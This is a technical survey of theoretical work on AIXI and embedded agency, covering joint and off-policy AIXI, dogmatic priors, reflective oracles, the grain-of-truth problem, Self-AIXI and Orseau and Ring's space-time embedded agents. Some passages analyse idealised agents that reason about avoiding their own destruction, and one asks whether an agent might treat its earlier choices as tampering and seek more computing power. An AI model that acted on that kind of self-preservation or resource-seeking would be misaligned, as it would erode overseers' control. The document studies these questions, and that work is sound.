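For joint AIXI, a history in this environment is a sequence such as 11 00 00 11, in which each bit in an even position copies the bit before it. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had already shown in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that Solomonoff's predictor can fail on such a sequence. They were interested in classification, where the odd positions might hold images and the even positions their labels. The labels may follow a simple rule even if no program could have generated the images.

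The proof constructs the odd bits with a procedure designed to make the predictor fail. For a chosen number n, the procedure starts with an empty string and computes increasingly accurate lower estimates of M. Whenever the estimate for one of the string's two possible extensions rises above 2^−n, it adds the *other* bit. Each step gives up more than 2^−n of the probability, so there can be only finitely many steps. When they end, each extension has a probability of at most 2^−n. The string itself is much more probable, because a short program that contains n can run the procedure and print it. Leaving out constant factors, its probability is at least 1/n². For n = 20, that is 1/400 for the string and at most 1/524,288 for its two extensions together, so the predictor gives a probability of only about 1/1,300 to there being a next bit and the rest to the sequence being over.

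Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings together, making n grow fast enough to outweigh everything that came before, and then double every bit. A program that stops partway through the original sequence can be turned into one that stops at the matching place in the doubled sequence, with a fixed increase in length. So infinitely often, when the next bit is a copy of the last one, at least a fixed share of the probability is missing.

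Wyeth and Hutter use the odd bits of this sequence as joint AIXI's actions. Each factor in the formula for J is now the probability of a correct prediction, and infinitely many factors are at most some fixed number below 1, say 0.9. No factor is greater than 1, so the other factors cannot raise the product. The product is below 0.1 after 22 factors of at most 0.9, and it keeps falling toward zero. Factors that are all less than 1 do not always have a product of zero. For example, 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … never falls below about 0.288, because its factors approach 1 so quickly.

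On the same history, the probability AIXI's mixture assigns stays above w, while joint AIXI's falls to zero. Joint AIXI's predictor J therefore does not dominate AIXI's, because J's probability eventually falls below any fixed positive fraction of AIXI's.

One reason for the difference is that AIXI's hypothesis about the echo environment doesn't have to predict the actions, but every hypothesis in M does. Chiang and Wyeth (2025), in *Sleeping experts in the reflective Solomonoff prior*, discuss "sleeping experts", which make predictions only at certain times. They take the result of Lattimore and colleagues as a sign that ordinary Solomonoff induction cannot make full use of such experts if they alternate forever, but they have not proved this.

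Joint AIXI's error is also milder than it sounds. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct bit always stays above some positive constant, while the probability of the wrong bit becomes negligible by comparison. The agent keeps giving too much probability to the interaction ending, but it does not expect the environment to stop echoing. If one accepts Martin and colleagues' definition of death, the agent is repeatedly overestimating its chance of dying.

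The remedy is therefore to redistribute the missing probability. Suppose M assigns 0.6 to the correct bit and 0.01 to the wrong bit, and leaves 0.39 unassigned. Solomonoff's normalization divides each bit's probability by their sum, 0.61, which raises the correct bit's probability to about 0.98. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized predictor learns any computable rule that determines some of the bits, however arbitrary the other bits are.

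Their proof depends on the rule being computable, which makes it possible to check a program's output and cut it off at the first mistake. This makes the programs that predict the wrong next bit equivalent, up to a constant factor, to programs that print a finite string and halt. An earlier theorem by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky implies that along any infinite sequence, the weight of programs that print exactly the bits so far and halt becomes negligible compared with that of all programs whose output begins with those bits. The wrong bit's share therefore goes to zero.

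Wyeth and Hutter conclude that with normalization, joint AIXI's predictions become correct in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions anyone chooses. This is weaker than AIXI's guarantee, because it excludes random environments and gives no convergence rate. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* had left both questions open. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) determines convergence rates for computable patterns. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) extends the result to random rules for a predictor with access to a reflective oracle, but leaves the question open for the ordinary predictor.

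### Who chooses the bad actions?

An adversary who knows M chooses the actions that defeat joint AIXI. No program can generate them, because if one could, Solomonoff's convergence theorem would apply to the whole history and the predictor would succeed. Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case because joint AIXI's actions do not come from its own predictive distribution, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose a bad sequence, or whether it behaves well in reasonable environments.

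Joint AIXI might do well in the echo environment. The best policy is to choose 1 every turn, which produces the history 1111…, and a very short program prints that history. If joint AIXI settled on this policy, even its unnormalized predictions would converge to the truth. A proof that it fails here as an agent would have to show that its early mistakes keep it away from this policy, and nobody has shown that.

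Wyeth and Hutter also conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate joint AIXI's predictor, because actions can carry information about percepts that joint AIXI can use and AIXI cannot. To prove the conjecture, one would have to show that for any constant c, there is a history whose percepts get more than c times as much probability from joint AIXI's predictor as from AIXI's mixture. AIXI's mixture dominates every lower semicomputable environment, so the conjecture can be true only if joint AIXI's predictor is not lower semicomputable. It plausibly isn't, because it is built from ratios, and an estimate of a ratio can fall when the estimate of its denominator improves.

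The conjecture still appears to be open. None of the titles Wyeth had posted by August 2026 mentions an answer, though titles are weak evidence. Wyeth and Hutter did find a third mixture that dominates both of the others. It uses joint AIXI's hypotheses but reweights them only by how well they predict percepts, not by how well they predict the agent's actions.

These results are odd support for the original complaint, because the agent with the proven weakness is the one that treats its actions as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter remark that the difficulty of proving anything about this agent justifies Hutter's decision to give AIXI a separate mixture for environments.

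### When something tampers with the actions

Another of Wyeth's theorems concerns ordinary AIXI and is closer to the anvil problem. He and Hutter had disagreed about whether AIXI could learn that its thinking is physical if someone put electrodes in its hardware and changed its actions. They eventually realized that they were using different definitions. AIXI's formula determines what it does after a history of its own choices, but the formula can be extended in more than one way to histories that include actions AIXI would not have chosen.

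The usual extension puts the performed actions in the history. AIXI then reacts as if a less competent friend had been playing the game and had just handed over the controls. It learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's bad moves, so it has no reason to expect more of them. Wyeth's alternative, off-policy AIXI, ignores the performed actions. It works out from the percepts what AIXI would have done at each turn and puts those actions in the history instead.

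For example, suppose that action 1 brings a reward of 1 and action 0 brings nothing, but a faulty wire swaps the two actions one time in five. There is also a third action, which the wire does not affect and which always brings 0.9. After enough experience with all three, the two versions differ as follows:

| | Usual extension | Off-policy AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Action in the history | The one performed | The one AIXI would have chosen |
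| Expected reward for choosing action 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Expected reward for choosing the third action | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Choice | Action 1 | Third action |
| Average reward received | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Performing action 1 always brings a reward of 1, as in the usual version. But choosing action 1 does not always lead to performing it, and the usual version leaves this out.

The theorem covers any rule f for altering actions and any environment μ. Let μ_f be the environment that applies f to each action it receives and then responds as μ would. If f alters off-policy AIXI's actions in μ, every possible sequence of percepts has the same probability as when an undisturbed AIXI acts in μ_f, so the expected reward is also the same. In the example, μ_f is a world where action 1 pays off 80 per cent of the time. The proof works because off-policy AIXI's choices depend only on its percepts, so treating the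 tampering as part of the environment changes no probabilities.

If a program can compute both μ and f, then μ_f is one of AIXI's hypotheses, so AIXI can learn about the tampering, as the anonymous specialist told Bensinger. The specialist's argument requires the agent's history to contain the actions it chose, which the theorem states explicitly as a condition.

Wyeth then gives an informal argument that off-policy AIXI would avoid the anvil. Before the engineers connect it to anything powerful, they teach it some physics and interfere with its hardware in harmless ways. It learns that physical events in the chip alter its actions according to physical laws. From those laws it can predict that crushing the chip would alter its actions permanently and perhaps end its reward for good, so it leaves the anvil alone. It can reach this conclusion without representing its choices as the output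 of the chip.

The theorem supports only part of this argument. It equates two agents but does not show that either learns about anvils in time. It also assumes that AIXI's exact choice exists on every turn, even when something prevents the machine from carrying it out. A real machine would compute an approximation, which would change if the machine had more computing power. Wyeth could not prove whether such a machine would regard its earlier, poorer choices as tampering and seek more computing power to reduce it. He also suspected that off-policy AIXI can learn about its embedding only from the effects of interference, not simply by noticing that computers exist.

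The theorem also assumes that the agent remembers its past percepts accurately. Orseau and Ring (2012) dropped this assumption and studied agents whose memories the environment can change. They showed that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal, and that even with infinite computing power it is hard to guarantee that memories are trustworthy.

### A proven failure without embedding

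The most damaging theorem about AIXI applies to the standard agent, which is separate from its environment and has that environment in its hypothesis class. The weights AIXI gives its hypotheses depend on the choice of universal machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This choice hardly matters for prediction, because changing the machine adds at most a constant to the number of errors on a computable sequence. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

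For any computable policy π and any small positive number ε, Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine on which AIXI follows π as long as π's expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above ε. The construction starts with an ordinary mixture ξ and adds an environment that behaves like ξ until the agent departs from π, and then gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call going to hell. The new mixture gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2.

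While the agent follows π, both components predict the same percepts, so no evidence can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.1, hell's share of the total weight stays at 10/11 and ξ's at 1/11. Departing from π yields 0 in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If π has an expected value of 0.2, AIXI sticks to it, even if another policy would yield 1. Leike and Hutter call the new weighting a dogmatic prior.

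AIXI with a dogmatic prior can do worse than chance. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a policy π that gets every third bit right scores 1/3. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π also scores 1/3, while random guessing scores 1/2. An AIXI that looks only one turn ahead succeeds at this task, because the threat of hell is too far in the future to affect it.

These machines are contrived, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes them. With ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only 4 extra bits to simulate an ordinary one, so it would pass a requirement that a good machine be able to do this with few extra bits. The number of extra bits an ordinary machine needs to simulate the dogmatic one depends mainly on how complicated π is, and π can be very simple. Leike and Hutter regard the machines as unnatural, but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

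The theorem also undermines the claim that AIXI is optimal. Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure also uses a universal machine, and AIXI gets the top score only if both use the same one. Otherwise its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, because for any policy and any rival, there is an environment that gives the policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival nothing from the point where their actions first differ.

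This also shows that the choice of machine alone can decide whether AIXI drops the anvil. Let π be a policy that begins by dropping the anvil. Its expected reward under ξ is above zero, because ξ includes environments where following π earns reward, so we can choose a positive ε below it. On the machine built from this π and ε, AIXI drops the anvil in its first turn. If π is instead a policy that never touches anvils, there is another machine on which AIXI leaves them alone as long as its expected reward for doing so stays above ε.

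Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. AIXI has to start collecting rewards before it knows much, so it may never test the assumptions it began with. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent adds deliberate exploration, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every environment in the class, whichever machine it uses. To do this, however, it has to try actions that it already believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, so it would be more likely than AIXI to drop an anvil on its own head.

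## Can AIXI be rebuilt so that it can model agents like itself?

AIXI's guarantees apply only if its mixture contains the true environment, and the mixture contains no environment that includes a second AIXI. So if two AIXIs interact, no theorem guarantees that either will learn to predict the other.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing agents to the hypothesis class one at a time fails. Suppose two players each consider a set of policies the other might follow, and player 1's best policy is missing from player 2's set. Adding it changes what player 2 expects, and so may change player 2's best policy to one missing from player 1's set. Adding that one may change player 1's best policy again. The players need a set that already contains the best policies for agents who are uncertain about which policy in the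 set they face.

The problem of building an agent that can model agents like itself is called the grain-of-truth problem, after a condition in a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. The theorem is about players who repeat a known game forever. If each player gives some positive probability to what the others actually do (the grain of truth) and plays optimally given its beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

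For a long time only small sets with this property were known. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting in any one round but both do better if both cooperate. Every policy in the set cooperates until some fixed turn or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these policies it faces, its best reply is also in the set. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, makes the set lose this property.

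### Why a stronger oracle only moves the problem

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether a given program ever stops. It would help a Solomonoff inductor, which has to find the next bit of every hypothesis even though some hypotheses run forever without printing another bit.

But Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) point out in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that the inductor is now a program with a halting oracle, and a halting oracle only answers questions about programs without one. If we add programs with halting oracles to the hypothesis class, the inductor needs a stronger oracle to tell which of them halt. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* states the general rule that, whatever deterministic oracle the hypotheses may use, a program with the same oracle cannot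 compute the probabilities of the best predictor for that class. A program with a stronger oracle can compute them, but if the hypotheses may use that oracle too, the same problem recurs for the larger class.

A single oracle that answered questions about programs using that same oracle would end the regress, but it couldn't always give a definite answer that was correct. For example, a program D could query the oracle about D's own output and then output the opposite, so either answer, 0 or 1, would be wrong. Allowing the oracle to give arbitrary answers about programs that run forever doesn't help, because D always halts.

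### An oracle that can answer at random

A reflective oracle answers questions about probabilities. The programs can flip coins, and a query consists of a program T, an input x and a number p. It asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle O has to obey two rules:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O(T, x, p) is 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, O(T, x, p) is 0.

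In all other cases the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. These cases arise when T's probability of outputting 1 is exactly p, and they can also arise when T sometimes runs forever.

Suppose D queries the oracle on whether D outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so D outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, D would output 1 more than half the time, so the first rule would require q to be 1. If q were above 1/2, D would output 0 more than half the time, so the second rule would require q to be 0. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because when the oracle flips a fair coin, D outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither rule applies.

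The coin need not be fair. If D queries the oracle about the threshold 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives q = 0.7, and D outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3. Because D outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, its probability of outputting 1 has to equal the threshold, which is the only point where the oracle can give either answer.

An oracle has to be consistent for every program at once, including programs that query the oracle about each other. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that such oracles exist. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem and is closely related to the proof that games have Nash equilibria.

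The oracle also fills in the missing probability in Solomonoff's hypotheses. Suppose T outputs 1 half the time and 0 a fifth of the time, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0 for thresholds above 0.8. Under the strict version of the definition, its answers switch at a single point in between, say 0.6. A program can locate this point to any precision by querying 1/2, then 3/4, and so on, halving the interval each time. The completed hypothesis assigns probability 0.6 to a 1 and 0.4 to a 0, which add up to 1.

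### Approximating the oracle

The original existence proof gives no way to find a reflective oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein supplied a procedure that converges to one. It lists all possible queries, and at stage k it guesses the oracle's answer probabilities for the first k, in multiples of 2^−k. It then runs the programs in those queries for k steps to check whether the guesses break either rule. If the guesses pass, it refines them at the next stage. If no refinement passes, it goes back and changes an earlier guess. There are only finitely many guesses at each stage, and rounding a true reflective oracle always gives guesses that pass, so the procedure can't keep returning to the same stage forever.

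This makes the oracle limit computable, so an ordinary computer can approximate it. The rebuilt agent's optimal policies are then limit computable too, whereas Leike and Hutter achieved this for AIXI only by accepting nearly optimal actions.

It also follows that a reflective oracle does not, in general, let programs decide halting. If every reflective oracle did, a program could use its oracle to calculate the oracle's answer about the program itself, and then reliably do the opposite. The answer would no longer be random at the critical point, so the contradiction would return.

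### Reflective Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used these oracles to rebuild Solomonoff induction. The hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle, which supplies the missing outputs of programs that sometimes run forever. A program with access to the same oracle can compute a mixture of these hypotheses, so the new predictor belongs to its own hypothesis class.

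One test of reflective Solomonoff induction is an environment that always outputs the bit the predictor considers less likely. One could build such an environment around any real predictor. An ordinary Solomonoff inductor has no guarantee of predicting well there, because its hypotheses don't include a program that computes its own predictions exactly. The reflective version includes this environment among its hypotheses and converges to the correct prediction, which assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit being 1.

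Because the predictor belongs to its own hypothesis class, it also avoids a failure that Wyeth and Hutter proved for joint AIXI. In that failure, an adversary chooses the actions and the predictor never becomes fully confident that the environment will echo them. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* proves that the predictor avoids this by constructing a hypothesis that copies the predictor's own forecasts for the actions and follows the echo rule for the percepts. Programs with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so the hypothesis is in the class and the predictor's total loss relative to it has a fixed bound.

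Suppose the bound is 10 bits. The two agree about every action, so the whole difference comes from the percepts. The predictor loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct echo a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most ten times, no matter who chooses the actions.

The same paper proves that the predictor is calibrated on every infinite sequence, even those that no hypothesis in the class describes. If it keeps giving the next bit about a 70 per cent chance of being 1, about 70 per cent of those bits turn out to be 1. An ordinary Bayesian predictor has no such guarantee when the truth is outside its class. But calibration is a modest property, since a forecaster can have it by always giving the long-run average, without noticing any pattern.

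Reflective AIXI adds actions and rewards. Each environment is now a program with the oracle that takes the agent's actions as input, and the agent plans over a mixture of these environments. For AIXI, the hard step was choosing between actions whose values it could only approximate. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solve this with a single query. If V(α) and V(β) are the values of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1, they construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

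(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2

and ask the oracle whether this is more than 1/2. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes α. If the values are exactly equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal. The optimal policy is thus a program with access to the oracle, and other agents' hypotheses can include it.

### What happens when such agents meet?

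The 2016 paper assumes a computable game with finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, and a computable function that discounts later rewards. It also assumes that all players use the same reflective oracle. The paper's class of policies contains every computable policy. It solves the grain-of-truth problem because it also contains the optimal policies of Bayesian agents whose priors cover the class.

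How the agents play depends on what they know. If each knows the game and the others' policies, there is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is optimal given the others. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. An opponent could exploit a predictable choice, so in equilibrium both sides are equally good and each player picks one at random. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* traces this randomness to the oracle's coin flips. It also notes that an agent's environment can contain other agents without labeling them as players.

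If the players know the game but have to learn about each other, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem should apply. Leike and colleagues said that this result followed immediately, but Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) judged that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved it. (Leike and Taylor worked on both papers.) The 2025 paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, proves that in a computable game repeated forever, Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over this class eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

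If Bayesian players don't know the game either, a grain of truth is not enough to make them learn to play well. Suppose that in matching pennies the player who wants a match repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the time but could win every time by always showing heads. The second wins one third of the time but could win every time by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither player changes policy if each starts with one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, which make it believe that any departure from its present policy would probably bring zero reward forever.

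Leike and colleagues instead use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. This makes it try things that a Bayesian planner might avoid forever. In any computable game, the probability that a given player is within any chosen margin of its best reply tends to 1. This holds even if the players start out unaware of each other. The result covers only situations that arise, since players may remain wrong about what would have followed moves that nobody made.

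Earlier impossibility theorems seemed to rule out these results. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that when the payoffs in a game such as matching pennies are changed by tiny random amounts, rational players almost never learn to predict one another. Players have a reason to randomize only when their options are exactly tied in value, and a random change almost always breaks the tie. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues answer that their class has only countably many members, so it does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can complete the players' hypotheses in a way that restores the tie. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes mixed strategies in this theory depend on exact equalities between values.

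### Should the self-model be part of the world-model?

Reflective AIXI can model a copy of itself as another agent, but it still treats its own actions as free inputs instead of predicting them. Several later agents do predict their own actions.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent with one mixture over environments and another, its self-model, over policies it might be following. For each action, it estimates the result of taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts, and it chooses the action with the best result. This replaces AIXI's search through all future plans with a single step of improvement on the agent's predicted behavior. In experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI did better than one of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

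Catt and colleagues proved, under two unproved assumptions, that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's. The first assumption is that the class of policies Self-AIXI considers includes its own, which is the grain-of-truth problem again. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues used reflective oracles to define such a class. The second is a technical condition on how well the agent would perform after actions it does not take.

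In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) uses an example suggested by a forum user called Diffractor to show what can go wrong without this condition. Suppose an agent wants to reach another island and can easily swim there. Arriving is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent is only 40 per cent sure that it would swim after jumping in, jumping is worth 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would jump, because it assumes that it will carry out its own plan.

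Wyeth's alternative, self-reflective AIXI, puts the self-model inside the world-model by using a single reflective mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts. It again plans only one step ahead. Like off-policy AIXI, it can learn when its actions will go wrong. In one of Wyeth's examples, radiation in a room scrambles a cleaning robot's actions. An ordinary AIXI would keep going back, planning to behave properly this time, but self-reflective AIXI can learn to predict its own bad behaviour there and stay out.

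An agent's doubt about its own future actions protects the robot but also keeps the swimmer on shore. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with almost complete trust in itself will be nearly optimal, but later marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated.

With a reflective oracle, an agent's predictions depend little on whether it models itself separately from its environment. Wyeth argues that the joint mixture and the product of two separate mixtures dominate each other, so their probabilities for any history differ by at most a fixed factor. An agent can therefore learn whether its actions and its environment are connected, whichever kind of model it starts with. Nobody has proved such an equivalence for ordinary mixtures, and Wyeth and Hutter's theorem about joint AIXI is evidence against one.

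Such a factor can still affect decisions, especially early on. Meulemans and colleagues build their theory on this effect. Their agents have beliefs over "universes", each describing the agent and its environment together. Because shorter descriptions get more weight, an agent starts out expecting others to resemble it. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing a second, unrelated one may take another 1,000, while describing a copy of the first adds only a few bits.

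Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent believes with probability c that the other player will make the same choice it does, its expected payoff is 3c for cooperating and c + 5(1 − c) for defecting. Cooperating is better when c is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Reflective AIXI would defect, because it assumes the other player's action would stay the same if it changed its own.

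Meulemans and colleagues regard the agent's reasoning as rational for agents that are part of the world. But the same evidential reasoning can make joint AIXI prefer one of two actions when neither affects the reward. Whether the reasoning helps depends on whether the other player's choice is actually correlated with the agent's own, and an agent that always cooperates gets little evidence of what would happen if it defected. The agents therefore provably approach a subjective equilibrium, in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs. They converge to an equilibrium based on the true similarities between agents only under further conditions.

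These agents also need a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues provide it in two ways. They extend reflective oracles to universes, and they introduce the reflective universal inductor, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself. They prove that such a predictor exists. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* later brought the two approaches closer by constructing an optimal predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the reflective-oracle class. A program that consults this predictor can therefore describe the same environments as one that consults the oracle.

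| Agent | Where is its self-model? | Is its policy in the relevant class? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | It has none | No |
| Reflective AIXI | It has none, but its environment can contain copies of it | Yes, with a reflective oracle |
| Self-AIXI | Separate from the world-model | Assumed in 2023, shown in 2025 with a reflective oracle |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Part of the world-model | Yes, with a reflective oracle |
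| Meulemans and colleagues' agents | Part of the world-model | Yes, with a reflective oracle or a reflective universal inductor |

### Which oracle?

There are many reflective oracles, and which one agents use can determine what they do. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Each driver's program asks the oracle whether the other driver is more likely to keep right than left, then keeps to the likelier side. This allows exactly three patterns: both always keep right, both always keep left, or both choose at random and collide half the time. All three come from equally correct oracles, including the pattern with collisions.

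If the drivers share an oracle of the first kind, they coordinate perfectly without ever having met. If one driver's oracle returns "right" and the other's returns "left", they collide, even though each oracle is consistent. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players share an oracle. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for an agent that is only predicting itself, since it can use one oracle for both its self-model and its world-model.

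The oracle is also free to choose some of its answers about programs that run forever, and these answers can encode any information. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues note that every probability measure, even an uncomputable one, is therefore computable with some reflective oracle. The ordinary computable measures are computable with every reflective oracle, but whether any other measures are is an open question.

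### What the repair leaves out

According to *From AGI to ASI*, the work of Meulemans and colleagues addresses AIXI's inability to consider itself as embedded in its environment. Their agent also predicts its own actions, and its hypotheses can include other agents as powerful as itself. Soares wanted a theory of naturalized induction to cover more than this kind of prediction.

The rebuilt versions of AIXI still assume unlimited computing power. In slides on reflective AIXI, Fallenstein states that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another. Limit computability doesn't solve this problem, because it gives no bound on how long a good approximation takes. Wyeth no longer thinks the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computing power, though studying approximations might help.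 He acknowledges that a theory of unlimited embedded agents risks being a "theory of nothing", because any agent inside a computationally limited universe is limited too.

For the same reason, these theories explain little about self-improvement. An agent with AIXI's computing power has no use for a calculator, a notebook or a faster chip. Self-reflective AIXI might learn that its actions go better after someone repairs its hardware, but Wyeth proves nothing about this, and such a repair would restore the agent's intended actions without improving how it reasons.

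Wyeth also objects to Soares's Heating Up game, in which an agent that computes too much destroys its prize. He argues that an approximation of AIXI could learn that some computations produce heat if it controls which ones it runs, and that the test is unfair if it has no such control. He prefers a version in which overheating makes the agent take unintended actions, which self-reflective AIXI can learn to predict. That version tests whether the agent can predict which actions will go wrong rather than whether it can decide how much to think, so the theory still doesn't cover Soares's original game.

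Finally, none of these agents has a definite physical location. A universe, as Meulemans and colleagues define it, assigns probabilities to sequences of actions and percepts. Two universes that assign the same probabilities are identical, even if the agent's computer is in a robot's head in one and in a basement in the other. Reflective oracles also remove one way of representing the agent's destruction. Because the oracle completes every hypothesis, no hypothesis assigns any probability to the percepts stopping. An agent that foresees an anvil landing on its computer therefore has to represent the result as percepts that go on forever, such as a black screen and a reward of 0.

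## Can the problem be solved by dropping the agent-environment boundary?

The rebuilt versions of AIXI can predict their own behaviour, but they still interact with the world through actions and percepts. Two other proposals begin with a world and put the agent inside it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, asked which string of bits a programmer should write into the world. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, asked how an agent could locate itself in a description of the world that gives it no special place.

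### The agent as a string of bits

Orseau and Ring started from the intelligence measure that AIXI maximizes and changed it in three steps. They first combined it with Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, which made the agent a program of limited length with a limited number of computing steps per turn. Each turn, the agent outputs an action and the program that will replace it, so only the agent can change its own program.

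Next they moved the program and its memory into the environment, as in their earlier work on agents whose code the environment can overwrite. The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and percepts, because the environment can write anything into its memory. The environment can also read the agent's code and base rewards on it. For every agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment.

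At this stage an infinitely fast device outside the world still runs the code. The last step removes the device, and the environment itself computes the agent. The definition no longer needs a time limit, because the world determines how much computing happens between one turn and the next. The value of a history is now

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ[πₜ] ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · (γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ))

and the best agent is the string π₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁).

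Here π₁ is the string that the programmers write, and πₜ is whatever that part of the world contains in turn t. ρ gives the probability of those contents, given what was there before. The utility function u scores the history so far from 0 to 1, and γₜ is the weight of turn t. The V on the right repeats the calculation for later turns. The programmers are prepared to write at most l bits, and this limit applies only to π₁.

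For example, suppose u is 1 as long as some pattern in the string survives, and only the next two turns count, with a weight of 1/2 each. String A does nothing. Its pattern is certain to survive the first turn and survives the second with probability 0.5, so A is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.75. String B can avoid danger, but its machinery has a 0.1 probability of destroying the pattern at once. Otherwise the pattern survives both turns, so B is worth 0.9 and the programmers should write B.

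Orseau and Ring imagine such a pattern, which they call the agent's heart, in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so a good first string has to avoid them. They add that πₜ can be larger than the original agent and even cover the whole grid, in which case the goal can be to have as many cells switched on as possible, anywhere on the grid.

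AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every turn, but Orseau and Ring's takes only one, before the world starts. They conclude that only the process that writes π₁ makes a genuine choice, and that everything afterwards is just the world running. Their formula also scores strings of code rather than the functions that code computes, so it can represent Soares's Heating Up game.

### What the user has to supply

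Soares thought this sheds little light on naturalized induction, because ρ must already describe our beliefs about the world. Orseau and Ring admitted that they greatly lacked insight into ρ. They suggested a universal mixture like Solomonoff's, biased with whatever relevant knowledge we have.

Whether the formula gives a sensible answer would depend mostly on that bias. Suppose ρ is a plain Solomonoff mixture and π₁ is a thousand-bit program. A hypothesis that prints π₁ and then prints zeros forever is much shorter than one that simulates a world with a computer that runs π₁. The plain mixture therefore favours worlds in which the agent's code never runs, and the value of π₁ hardly depends on what it computes. The user has to add the knowledge that a computer will run the string. Soares's objection is right about induction, but the formula still states precisely what a programmer with a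 given ρ should do.

Wyeth and Hutter grant that the definition seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. AIXI's formula describes a predictor and a planner, and people have proved theorems about them. Orseau and Ring's formula doesn't imply that the best string predicts or plans. In a Game of Life world without gliders, an inert block of cells would keep its heart intact forever, and no string could do better. Orseau and Ring regard this generality as a strength in dealing with self-reference, since the best string will reason about itself exactly as much as is useful, but this leaves open how it would do so. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) returned to the subject in *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, later told Filan (2022),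 in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that the approach "did not really take off".

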